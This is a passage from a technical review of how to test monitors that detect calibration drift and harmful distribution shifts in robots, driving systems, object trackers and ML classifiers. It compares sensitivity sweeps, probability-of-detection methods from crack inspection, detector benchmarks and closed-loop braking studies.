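The detection rate doubles as noise rises from 34% to 46% above the assumed level. Cline and colleagues put the practical threshold at about 34%, where the monitor still misses more than half of the faults, but a safety case would need the level at which misses become rare. The lowest setting with no misses is 57%. The reported percentages are consistent with 30 runs per setting, and 30 detections in 30 runs are just enough to claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. However, one run at the next higher setting raised no alarm.

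They also varied a bias in the robots' speed and included runs without bias, 8% of which had an alarm. With biases between 0.4% and 1.6%, 0 to 12% of runs had an alarm, so alarms in that range are no more frequent than false ones. Detection then rose from 42% at a bias of 3.2% to 96% at 4%. Without the fault-free runs, a reader might have mistaken the 12% for weak detection of small biases. Cline and colleagues add that their filter adjusts its uncertainty estimate during operation, which can hide a small bias at first.

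A monitor can raise more alarms without giving better protection. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a planned path and a written explanation. They propose treating a change in the explanation as a warning that the path is unreliable. Each column of the table covers the same 1,996 scenes, and the last row is derived from the others.

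| | Mild noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation changed (alarm) | 18% | 53% |
| Path moved by more than 5 m on their distance measure | 19% | 71% |
| Alarms among scenes where the path moved that far | 79% | 63% |
| Alarms among the other scenes | 4% | 27% |
| Path moved that far without an alarm | 4% | 26% |

Alarms became about three times as common, but large undetected changes became more than six times as common. A sweep that records only the number of alarms, as Valentin's does, would make this warning appear to work better in severe noise. The warning compares each explanation with the one for the clean image, which a car on the road would not have, and it concerns single predictions instead of calibration. But the same problem could affect a calibration monitor if a mismatch also disturbs the measurements it relies on, as when the wet floor hides the robot's markers.

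The type of mismatch can matter as much as its size. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied 12 types of camera corruption at five severities to ten driving clips. A neural network scored the health of the images. Its score should have fallen as severity increased, but it fell steadily for only 6 of the 12 types. The correlation between its score and the true one was 0.77 for underexposed images but −0.16 for sensor noise. A sweep of exposure alone would have suggested that the score tracked severity well.

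A monitor can miss some kinds of change, however large they are. In an experiment in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the relationship between two variables weakened in 20 steps while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but standard tests for a change in the inputs didn't detect the drift at any step. One test produced occasional alerts, but these also occurred without drift and didn't become more frequent as the drift grew. A calibration monitor can in principle detect such a change, because it compares predictions with outcomes.

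A low detection rate at small magnitudes can be acceptable. The detector in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) detected corrupted road images better as the corruption increased but did badly on light fog, because lightly fogged images differ little from clear ones. If the car drives almost as well in light fog as in clear conditions, the missing alarms do no harm. The developer can check this only by measuring how well the car drives in the same sweep.

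*AMISS* (2026), a monitoring framework for navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, takes the opposite approach to Valentin's sweep by keeping the fault at one size, 25 nanotesla, and varying its type and timing. The fault affects either single points on the magnetic map at random times in the flight, or a whole stretch of the map at a random time or at the start. Repeated random trials give the rates of missed and false detections. The fault size is 6.25 times the normal error and was chosen to be borderline detectable, so the trials concentrate on the most informative region. But they can't measure how quickly detection worsens for smaller faults.

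A developer can also start from the acceptable miss rate and work backwards to the fault size. The method in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) does this for a system that estimates its position from camera images. It calculates the largest fault that the monitor could miss with the permitted probability, assuming the fault acts in the worst direction, and adds the resulting position error to the system's stated uncertainty. Where this calculation is possible, the safety case can include a limit on the undetected error instead of a list of detection rates.

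### How engineers test crack inspections

Inspectors who search aircraft parts for cracks have the same problem and established methods for solving it. The main reference is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on measuring how reliably an inspection method finds flaws. According to the handbook, the aim is to determine the largest crack the method can miss, not the smallest it can find. Likewise, it is more useful to know the largest drift a monitor can miss than to know that it once detected a tiny one.

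In a typical study, inspectors examine specimens that contain cracks of known sizes mixed with sites that have none. The analyst records each crack as found or missed and fits a curve for the probability of detection (POD), often a logistic one:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁a)),

where a is the size of the crack and the data determine b₀ and b₁. From the curve and its uncertainty, the analyst derives a quantity called a90/95, the crack size for which the study demonstrates 90% detection with 95% confidence. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) sets out the statistical procedure. The engineers who design the part then assume that a crack of this size is present and calculate whether the part will survive.

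The handbook recommends at least 60 cracks for found-or-missed data and three times as many sites without cracks. Crack sizes should cover the range in which the curve rises, since cracks that everyone finds or everyone misses add little information. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) repeats a recommendation to span detection probabilities from about 3% to 97%. None of Valentin's three settings is near the top of that range, so a curve fitted to them could locate 90% detection only by extrapolating.

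Testing a single mismatch size repeatedly is simpler than fitting a curve. If the true detection probability were only 90%, 29 detections in a row would have a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Observing 29 in a row therefore demonstrates at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. Demonstrating 95% detection requires 59 in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. If the developer decides in advance to allow one miss, demonstrating 90% detection takes 46 runs.

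These are minimum numbers, and a good monitor can easily fail such a test. One that detects 95% of drifts has only a 23% chance of detecting 29 in a row, and even one that detects 99% has only a 75% chance. A developer who stops at 29 runs therefore needs a monitor that performs much better than claimed. Repeating the test until it succeeds doesn't help, because an inadequate monitor would eventually pass too.

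Showing that false alarms are rare takes a similar number of trials. Parker and colleagues recommend testing at least 60 crack-free sites with no false calls. This result demonstrates a false-call rate of at most about 1% with only 50% confidence, or at most about 5% with 95% confidence. To confirm a calibration monitor's 5% false-alarm limit by experiment with 95% confidence, a developer would therefore need about 59 drift-free runs without an alarm, and many more if some runs contain one.

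Other rules in these documents concern the specimens and the inspectors, and they also apply to simulations. Parker and colleagues prefer real fatigue cracks to machine-cut slots, because slots of the same size are too alike and understate the variation in detection. A perfectly steady simulated drift is also too uniform, since worn tyres slip unevenly on a dusty floor. Parker and colleagues also insist on measuring every crack independently, because using the intended size can bias the curve. For a robot, this means measuring the coverage and position errors that each drift setting actually produces.

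The Department of Defense's handbook also rejects studies that use only the best inspector. Parker and colleagues ask for at least ten inspectors, chosen at random from those who might do the work. A developer could likewise vary the robots' sensors, floors and routes, because hundreds of runs with one simulated robot would give a precise detection rate for that robot alone.

The comparison is limited because an inspector examines a part on one occasion, while a monitor has to respond before a deadline. Larger cracks are also usually easier to find, so it is reasonable to model the probability of detection as a single curve that rises with crack size. For a calibration monitor with a deadline, that probability can fall as the mismatch grows.

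### A sweep that could support a safety claim

For example, dividing the allowance of 0.09 expected falls for the robot near the edge by the risk per approach gives the alarm's deadline, in approaches. The next table compares these deadlines with the predicted response of the restarted monitor (CUSUM) with a threshold of 1,000. It assumes that the robot states a standard deviation of 0.3 m throughout, that its real standard deviation changes after a long healthy period, and that it learns its true position on every approach.

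| Real standard deviation | Deadline, in approaches | Predicted average delay | Predicted share of runs with an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 m | about 2,400 | about 340 | almost all |
| 0.4 m | about 500 | about 120 | almost all |
| 0.45 m | about 120 | about 70 | about 95% |
| 0.6 m | about 10 | about 30 | almost none |

As the mismatch grows, the alarm comes sooner, but the time until the deadline shrinks faster. Valentin's summary, that the monitor responds earlier and more often to larger mismatches, would be true of every row, including the last, where the alarm almost always comes too late. Additional settings between 0.45 m and 0.6 m would be the most informative, because the share of timely alarms drops sharply in that range.

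The sweep should also include runs at 0.3 m and 0.33 m, where the argument does not require an alarm. Over 10,000 approaches, this monitor would raise a false alarm on roughly a quarter of calibrated robots, and it would almost always raise an unneeded alarm at 0.33 m. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on the consequences of using the fallback, but the developer should know them before choosing the threshold.

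Coverage alone is not enough to measure the mismatch, because different types of error can reduce coverage equally but carry different risks. A real standard deviation of 0.45 m lowers the coverage of the 90% intervals to about 73%. A constant 0.3 m overestimate of the distance, with the stated standard deviation correct, lowers it to about 74%, so the monitor should respond almost equally fast. But the overestimate leaves about 1,000 approaches before the allowance runs out, while the larger spread leaves about 120. The developer therefore needs a separate series of runs for each type of error, with its own deadlines. For this robot, the types might include a larger spread, a constant offset, over-confidence only near the edge, brief wet patches, and rare large errors from confusing two shelves. Based on the earlier calculations, the monitor is expected to miss the last two, but the sweep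 should include them so that the developer can state in the safety case which types need other protection.

The change should begin part-way through each run, at varying times. Leong's experiment is a good model. Each of its 800 streams contains a change with a known starting point and has a twin without the change. Leong counts a detection only if the alarm comes at or after the change and the monitor raises no alarm on the twin. By this rule the monitor detected 86.8% of changes. Ignoring the twins raises the figure to 91.5%, but the additional alarms might have occurred without the change. Leong also tested the false-alarm rate on a more varied mix of text, closer to what a deployed classifier receives. The rate was 5.4 times as high until the monitor was recalibrated, which suggests that the robot's drift-free runs should include its full range of floors and loads.

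Leong registered the design before running the experiment, although the published results cover a reduced version of it. The robot's developer could also record the predicted response curve in advance, as in the table. If the results matched it, that would be evidence that the developer understands the monitor well enough to interpolate between the tested sizes. If only 60% of runs at 0.4 m had a timely alarm where the theory predicts nearly all, something in the simulation would violate the theory's assumptions, perhaps clustered misses. The developer should find the cause before relying on the other rows.

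The number of runs needed depends on the detection rate being claimed. At 0.4 m, where the monitor should almost never be late, 59 timely alarms in 59 runs would demonstrate 95% detection. At 0.45 m, a monitor with a true rate of 95% would pass the 59-run test only about 5% of the time, so the developer should claim 90% there and plan several hundred runs with a fixed number of permitted misses. In both cases, a late or missing alarm counts as a miss. Testing five types of mismatch at six sizes, with 59 runs each, would take 1,770 runs, about 30 times as many as in Valentin's sweep. This is feasible in simulation because each run needs only computing time.

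The simulated robot should also receive its true position only as often as the real one does. If only every tenth approach has a floor marker, the predicted delays become ten times as long, so a monitor that meets three of the four deadlines in the table would, on average, miss all four in the warehouse.

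## Benchmark experiments: changes during operation and outcomes that arrive late or never

A benchmark runs several monitors on the same data, whereas a sensitivity sweep tests one monitor on many sizes of mismatch. A benchmark can therefore show whether a monitor designed for calibration does better than a general detector that ignores stated uncertainty. Farran compared PITMonitor, which checks for changes in calibration during operation, with seven existing detectors. All eight received the true outcome immediately after each prediction, which is often impossible in a deployed system.

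### How PITMonitor works

PITMonitor takes four steps for each new PIT value:

1. It ranks the value among all those so far, including the new one.
2. It turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1. If the new value is the largest of four, for instance, the monitor picks a random number between 0.75 and 1.
3. It finds which of 100 equal bins the number falls into. The factor for this prediction is 100 times that bin's share of the earlier numbers, with every bin starting at a count of one. A bin with 3% of them gives a factor of 3, and a bin with 0.5% gives a factor of 0.5.
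4. It multiplies its evidence by the factor, using shrinking start-time weights, and raises an alarm at 20.

If the PIT values are independent and all come from one distribution, the newest value is equally likely to have any rank. The numbers are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the factor averages 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

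This reasoning doesn't require the predictor to be calibrated. Suppose the robot near the edge states a standard deviation of 0.3 m, but its real errors have had a standard deviation of 0.4 m since its first day. Its PIT values have piled up at both ends from the start, so their ranks are still uniform. PITMonitor therefore treats the robot as healthy, and the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most 5%. If a mechanic then fits new tyres and the standard deviation of the errors drops to 0.3 m, the robot becomes calibrated and PITMonitor may raise an alarm. Farran suggests looking at the PIT values after an alarm to see whether calibration got better or worse.

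*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) reports the same weakness in a closely related monitor. In 50 simulated runs, a harmful change was present from the beginning, and the monitor accumulated no evidence of it. Even with 100 normal observations before the change, the monitor detected it in only a small fraction of runs.

In the robot's safety case, PITMonitor can therefore help check the assumption that conditions still match those in the tests, but not the sub-claim that the stated standard deviation is large enough, which the coverage monitor tests directly. PITMonitor can also miss a difference between the test floor and the warehouse if monitoring starts only in the warehouse. The developer could avoid this by first feeding it the PIT values from the test floor.

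PITMonitor also has limited time to detect a change, because it adds the values after the change to the ones it uses for ranking. If the robot drifts from 0.3 m to 0.4 m, about 22% of new PIT values at first fall in the outermost tenth of the ranks. Once the robot has made as many predictions after the drift as before it, only about 15% do. A long healthy period also makes the bins slow to adapt. After 1,000 healthy predictions, the coverage monitor with the same start-time weights needs about 288 predictions to detect this drift. Farran's formula for the average factor implies that PITMonitor needs more than 400, even though the formula ignores this weakening of the signal. Farran recommends using fewer bins or resetting them periodically.

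### The benchmark

Farran trained a neural network on artificial data and checked that it was accurate and well calibrated. The network then made predictions on 10,000 new streams of data. In each stream, the rule linking inputs to outcomes stayed the same for 2,500 predictions and then changed for another 2,500. The change was abrupt, gradual, or local. A local change first affected only part of the input space and then spread in stages. The table lists the four detectors with the fewest false alarms. Delays are measured in predictions and averaged over the streams in which the detector found the change.

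| Detector | False alarms before the change | Detected: abrupt / gradual / local | Delay: abrupt / gradual / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% / 90.0% / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |

ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure. It keeps a window of recent data and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. For both detectors, the false alarm and detection rates add up to 100%, so each detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. Their detection rates therefore differ only because their false alarm rates do. The changes were too large for these rates to show which detector is better at finding changes.

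The delays also indicate that the changes were large. After 2,500 healthy predictions, PITMonitor's evidence has to grow by a factor of up to 125 million, which in 77 predictions means its logarithm must rise by roughly 0.2 per prediction. For the robot's drift to 0.4 m, even a monitor that knew the new error distribution in advance would gain only 0.10 per prediction. ADWIN by default checks for a change only at every 32nd prediction. The first check after the change comes 27 or 28 predictions later, and ADWIN probably raised most of its alarms at that check. Neither delay is a good guide to how soon PITMonitor or ADWIN would detect worn tyres.

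The false-alarm rates cover only 2,500 predictions, or about four minutes of operation for a component that predicts ten times a second. PITMonitor's 5% limit on false alarms holds for any length of operation, provided the PIT values keep coming from one distribution. ADWIN limits false alarms within a window but not over a whole stream. If its false alarms continued at 0.9% per 2,500 predictions, ADWIN would raise one on about two in three such components within eight hours. Nobody has measured whether that rate would continue, which would require a much longer benchmark.

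The benchmark also did not include the situation in which a calibration monitor is most useful, where the stated uncertainty changes but the errors do not. All three changes altered the rule the network had learned, so its errors grew and a detector that monitors errors could respond. If a software update instead lowered the robot's stated standard deviation from 0.4 m to 0.3 m while its real errors stayed at 0.4 m, ADWIN could not detect the change from the errors alone. PITMonitor could, because the PIT values would change.

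PITMonitor needed more than three-quarters of the remaining stream to detect the local change. This delay is a serious weakness for a robot that becomes over-confident only near the edge. PITMonitor also estimates when a change began. Its estimates were off by an average of only 1.2 predictions for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual change, but by 1,839 for the local change, because it tends to pick the strongest stage instead of the first. A developer who relied on that last estimate when investigating an alarm would treat many over-confident predictions as sound.

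The other four detectors raised false alarms on about 90% or more of the streams. Farran ran the existing detectors with their default settings, and four of the seven accept only a right-or-wrong signal. For those, Farran counted any error above the median as wrong, so a healthy network was counted as wrong half the time. These results are more informative about untuned detectors than about what the methods can achieve.

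### Repeated tests without a correction

Many developers repeatedly run an ordinary statistical test on recent data instead of using a specialised detector. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong, using a language model that grades the answers of another AI product. The model scored a fixed set of answers that people had already scored, and Li tracked the gap between the model's scores and the human ones. Each time a new score arrived, about 240 times per stream, a test at the 5% level compared the recent gap with its original value.

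Nothing changed in these streams, but the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the 60 streams in one dataset and 67% of the 60 in the other. A monitor based on e-values, with a false-alarm limit of 10%, raised a false alarm on about 3% of the same streams.

Li also tested the Page–Hinkley detector, which had raised false alarms on 99.6% of Farran's streams with its default settings. Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams without a change, and its false-alarm rates were 8% and 3% in the two sets of streams. A poor result with default settings is therefore weak evidence against a method. But the tuned detector detected a real update of the grading model in only 8% of streams in the first set and 40% in the second, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-value monitor. Its threshold is also reliable only for streams of the length Li used to set it.

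### When the outcome arrives

All these monitors compare predictions with outcomes, so they are of little use until the outcome is known. A car that forecasts a pedestrian's position three seconds ahead can check the forecast three seconds later, a delay that matters little for detecting gradual drift. But the car doesn't observe every outcome. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly may disappear behind a parked van, and such turns are the movements most likely to fall outside the forecast interval. Suppose real coverage is 78% and the car loses sight of half the misses but none of the hits. It then records coverage of 0.78/(0.78 + 0.11), or about 88%, and the coverage monitor would probably never raise an alarm at that level.

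Other outcomes arrive much later, for instance when people label recorded drives or a surveyor checks the robot's log. If each outcome arrives 450 approaches late, a drift to 0.4 m leaves only 50 comparisons before the robot's risk allowance runs out. That is no better than a floor marker on every tenth approach, and the alarm will often come too late.

Some outcomes never arrive. For example, in a warehouse without markers or a laser tracker, a robot's true position is never known. The developer then has to install a reference measurement system or find a substitute for the outcome, whose reliability depends on the assumption behind it.

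### Tracking the miss rate with true outcomes

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that true outcomes arrive, either at once or in delayed batches. Their method tracks the average of any bounded loss, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. From tests before deployment, it computes an upper limit on the normal miss rate. During operation, it computes a lower limit on the average miss rate so far, which remains valid however often the developer checks it. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The developer can also use a fixed threshold, such as the 14% miss rate allowed in the robot's safety argument.

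They applied this to an image classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. They added artificial fog at three strengths and counted a drop in this coverage rate as harmful if it exceeded 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently caused a harmful drop, but a detector of unfamiliar images might have raised an alarm for all three. In another experiment, shifting handwritten digits reduced a classifier's accuracy the most, although to a person it looked like one of the mildest changes. It is therefore risky to judge from the inputs alone whether a change is harmful.

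A miss rate averaged since the start responds slowly to a late change. If the robot makes 1,000 predictions with 10% misses and its miss rate then rises to 22%, the average passes 14% only after another 500 predictions, even without any statistical uncertainty. Those 500 predictions use up the whole allowance for a drift to 0.4 m. To find changes sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step, but this weakens the guarantee on false alarms, as it does for the restarted coverage monitor.

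Their method needs no substitute for outcomes, but the outcomes that arrive must be correct and representative. This condition fails for the car that loses sight of pedestrians and for the robot when a wet floor hides its markers.

### No outcomes: a second model that estimates errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use a second model in place of outcomes to estimate the size of the main model's error from the input alone. These estimates can be crude, so the method uses them only to flag cases where the error is probably large. Before deployment, when true errors are available, the method also measures how often it flags a case whose error is small.

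The monitor relies on a simple inequality:

share of large errors ≥ share of flagged cases − share of wrongly flagged cases.

Suppose the second model wrongly flags 2% of all cases in the tests and flags 20% of cases in operation. If wrong flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, at least 18% of cases in operation have large errors. This estimate doesn't require outcomes, but it assumes that the share of wrong flags hasn't risen. Amoukou and colleagues later checked this assumption against the true errors, which a developer without outcomes can't do. The assumption held in about half of their experiments, and in the others the share of wrong flags had often risen by less than 1 percentage point.

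Experiments on four datasets left certain groups out of the training data and then brought them back during operation. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the changes were real differences between states and years, the monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Those alarms came an average of about 430 observations after the change.

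The assumption protects only against false alarms. Even if it holds, the monitor can miss a rise in errors among the cases it doesn't flag. Worn tyres would cause such a rise in the robot's position errors. If the second model estimates these errors from camera images, it may have learned that they are large in dim corridors. Tyre wear doesn't change the images, so the flags stay rare while the real errors grow from 0.3 m to 0.4 m. Neither the position filter nor the second model accounts for tyre wear, so they fail together. The experiments with left-out groups were easier in this respect because the inputs changed.

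Amoukou and colleagues mention that a well-calibrated classifier's own probabilities could replace the second model. This may work for tracking accuracy, but it would be circular as a check on calibration. If the robot estimated its errors from its own stated standard deviation, the estimate would be 0.3 m however large the errors were.

### A few outcomes: correcting the substitute

A developer who can afford some true outcomes can use them to correct a substitute. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model fill in the missing outcomes and measure its bias on the cases where the truth is known. In the simplest version, the estimate is

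miss rate = substitute's rate without true outcomes + (true rate − substitute's rate) with true outcomes.

Suppose the robot re-estimates its past positions each evening from the whole day's data and uses these estimates as substitute outcomes. They give a miss rate of 12% on approaches without a marker and 11% on approaches with one. If the markers show a miss rate of 20% on the approaches that have them, the corrected estimate is 12 + (20 − 11) = 21%. The correction works even with a poor substitute, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the substitute's quality. A good substitute makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes earlier. The method can also give the substitute less weight when it agrees poorly with the true outcomes.

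Zhang and colleagues used one true outcome and 15 substitutes per time step, and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. The table gives the approximate alarm times in two of their experiments.

| | Image classifier, growing noise | Language model, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate passes the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm, true outcomes and substitutes | 760 | 500 |
| Alarm, true outcomes only | 800 | 530 |

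In both experiments, the substitutes shortened a delay of 200 or more steps by 30 or 40. In the image experiment, a monitor that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm. Better substitutes led to earlier alarms in the language-model experiment, where the average alarm came at step 509 when the weakest model filled in answers and at step 450 when the strongest did. These gains are useful but modest, given that substitutes outnumbered true outcomes 15 to 1.

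The method assumes that, at each time step, the cases with true outcomes come from the same distribution as the cases without. For the robot, this depends on where the markers are. Suppose they are all on the well-lit floor, where the robot misses 1% of the time, while near the edge it misses 22%. If the substitute gives 10% everywhere, the correction lowers the estimate near the edge to 10% + (1% − 10%) = 1%, which is further from 22% than the uncorrected estimate was. To avoid this, the developer could choose at random which approaches to measure with a laser tracker, including those near the edge. The choice must not depend on conditions that also affect the position errors, such as whether the floor is dry enough for the tracker's crew to work.

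### Losing track of an object

The car's outcomes for its pedestrian forecasts come from a tracker, software that follows a person from one video frame to the next. If the tracker jumps to someone else, the car compares its forecast with the wrong person's position. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, built a monitor for such failures. It gives every frame a quality score between 0 and 1 and multiplies its evidence by

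1 + λ × (required quality − measured quality),

where λ is a stake that the monitor sets from earlier frames. The evidence grows while quality is too low and shrinks while it is high enough. The monitor raises an alarm at 10, which limits false alarms to 10%.

In their main experiments, Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections, scoring how well the tracker's box matched one drawn by a person. They counted a tracker as failed once quality stayed too low for two seconds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 10% throughout. Average delays were 21 to 57 frames in three of the collections, or roughly one to three seconds. In the fourth, where objects move more slowly and quality declines gradually, they were 102 to 178 frames, or three to six seconds. Even the shorter delays are long compared with a three-second forecast, so a car would have to discard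 the outcomes it recorded shortly before the alarm.

A car on the road has no human-drawn boxes to compare the tracker's output with, so for this case Monroy Muñoz and colleagues calculate the score from the tracker's own confidence, for example from how closely the best match in the current frame resembles the target. They assume that this confidence falls when the tracker loses its target. It did fall in a traffic video where a motorcycle hid the tracked car, and the monitor raised an alarm. In a video of sheep, the tracker lost its target but the similarity score stayed high, so the evidence never grew. Two other scores, which compare current confidence with that of recent frames, eventually triggered an alarm.

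The tracker and the monitor can thus fail together when something in the scene resembles the target. Pedestrians in a crowd resemble one another, so the risk is greatest where the car most needs good outcomes. The 10% limit on false alarms still applies to claims about the tracker's confidence, but not to claims about whether it is following the right person.

### Checking the substitute

A substitute can also change during operation. Li studied this problem for the grading model, which stands in for human judgement. If its scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grading model has become stricter. To tell which, Li ran one monitor on the product and another on the fixed answers with human scores, which a change in the product can't affect. Li attributed the fall to the grading model if the monitor on the fixed answers raised an alarm before the product monitor did, or soon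 after.

Li made the grading model's scores artificially stricter in the 60 streams of the first dataset. This procedure correctly attributed the change to the grading model in all 60 when it used 200 fixed answers and the grading model rescored one of them after every fifth new item. With 50 fixed answers and a check only after every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 streams, because the product monitor received the faulty scores much faster and raised its alarm long before the monitor of the fixed answers had enough data.

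The robot's developer could use the same approach if a laser tracker supplies the true positions. A few reflectors bolted to surveyed points would serve as the fixed answers, since tyre wear doesn't affect their positions. But if the tracker measured them only once a week, a shift in its mounting could trigger the calibration monitor days before anyone noticed the cause. The developer might then widen the robot's stated uncertainty even though the fault was in the tracker.

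## Closed-loop studies: what happens after the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it lowers the risk. To test this, an experiment has to carry out the response and then count falls, collisions or near misses. Many studies instead check only whether a safety violation followed the alarm.

### Alarms without a response

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe under stated assumptions, for example about how fast a vehicle turns. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate during operation whether such a proof still applies. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and a formula combines these probabilities into a single confidence in safety. If the proof requires two assumptions, the simplest formula multiplies their probabilities, so 0.9 and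 0.8 give 0.72.

Multiplying the probabilities is exact only if the assumptions hold or fail independently. If they hold 90% and 80% of the time, both hold between 70% and 80% of the time, so the product, 72%, is a fairly cautious estimate. A single cause that causes errors in both monitors would be more dangerous, because both probabilities could then be too high.

The tests used a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One monitor checked whether the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof, and the other checked whether its recent movements fitted the model. The table gives the probability that a monitor assigned higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

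| | Hill car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

For the underwater vehicle, the product was only slightly better than the state monitor alone. In both systems, it also overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points at some confidence levels. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but raised its average calibration error from 11 to 31 points. The same tuning barely helped the hill car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not as the final assessment of safety. They did not connect it to a fallback, so they did not test whether acting on it would prevent harm.

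A calibration monitor could supply one of the probabilities, but the developer must first convert its evidence into a probability. Suppose the developer of the robot near the edge initially assigns a 10% chance to a drop in coverage from 90% to 80% and considers no other change. Evidence of 20 then raises the odds of that drop from 1:9 to 20:9, so the probability that the robot is still calibrated is about 31%.

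*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts violations directly. The monitor forecasts a car's path for the next five time steps, calculates its smallest clearance from any obstacle, and subtracts an allowance for forecast error. It raises an alarm if the remaining clearance is below the required distance.

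Adaptive conformal prediction sets the allowance so that past errors would have exceeded it at a working miss rate, which starts at the target of 10%. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the allowance, and each hit raises the rate by 0.05 points. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the average miss rate approaches 10% no matter how conditions change. The method also saves badly predicted paths, which the developer later uses to train additional forecasters, a step called incremental learning.

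| | Car in a hallway, five laser beams missing | Race car among five other cars |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of violations predicted* | | |
| Forecast alone | 48% | 82% |
| With adaptive allowance | 56% | 97% |
| With allowance and retraining | 94% | 98% |
| *Share of alarms that were correct* | | |
| Forecast alone | 100% | 71% |
| With adaptive allowance | 92% | 54% |
| With allowance and retraining | 76% | 59% |

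In the hallway, the allowance alone still missed 44% of violations, even though its guarantee on average coverage held. The guarantee counts every time step equally, but the car is in danger at only a few of them, such as sharp corners. The guarantee is also weak over short periods. With Lin and colleagues' settings, it ensures only 79.5% coverage over 200 predictions, and it takes 525 predictions to reach the 86% that the robot's safety argument needs. Lin and colleagues also gave the monitor error-free positions for the car and the obstacles. The simulated cars did not respond to the alarms, so the study measured how well the monitor predicts collisions but not how many a response would prevent.

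Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a criterion for when test pilots should abandon a manoeuvre. In their simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way, and the flight becomes unsafe if sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Nobody knows the aircraft's exact handling in advance, so the simulation draws it at random from a plausible range for each flight.

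The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings. It then checks whether the prediction lies closer to states that preceded failure in earlier simulations or to states from safe flights. The alert threshold, based on 50 unsafe flights, limits the share of unsafe flights that get no timely alert. In tests on 500 flights, repeated with ten sets of unsafe flights, the share of missed alerts stayed within the chosen limit. A simpler monitor that compared the predicted acceleration with 0.5 g did at least as well, but it works only where engineers can write the safety limit as a formula.

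With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can usefully guarantee is 1 in 51. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 unsafe flights. Any such guarantee also holds only if the real aircraft's handling comes from the simulated range, and test flights are partly meant to find out whether it does. No pilot took part, and people need roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, so the aircraft could reach the limit before the pilot had moved the controls. To show that the criterion prevents harm, Feldman and colleagues would have to simulate the pilot's reaction and the aircraft's recovery as well.

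### Braking and handing over

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) did carry out the response, in a simulation of a model car about half a metre long driving through crossing traffic. The car's planner solves an optimisation problem 20 times a second, and the solution includes a measure of how much effort it takes to avoid each obstacle. The monitor raises an alarm when this effort is high. It doesn't check calibration, but the response would be the same for an alarm from a calibration monitor.

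In 2,000 test scenarios, braking could still have prevented 309 collisions after the scenario started. The effort alarm came in time for 213 of them, and a set of 15 detectors based on distance and speed came in time for 146. Neither was in time for 78 collisions, typically missing by only 0.05 seconds. Chahine and colleagues then re-ran the 85 scenarios in which only the effort alarm had been in time, with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them.

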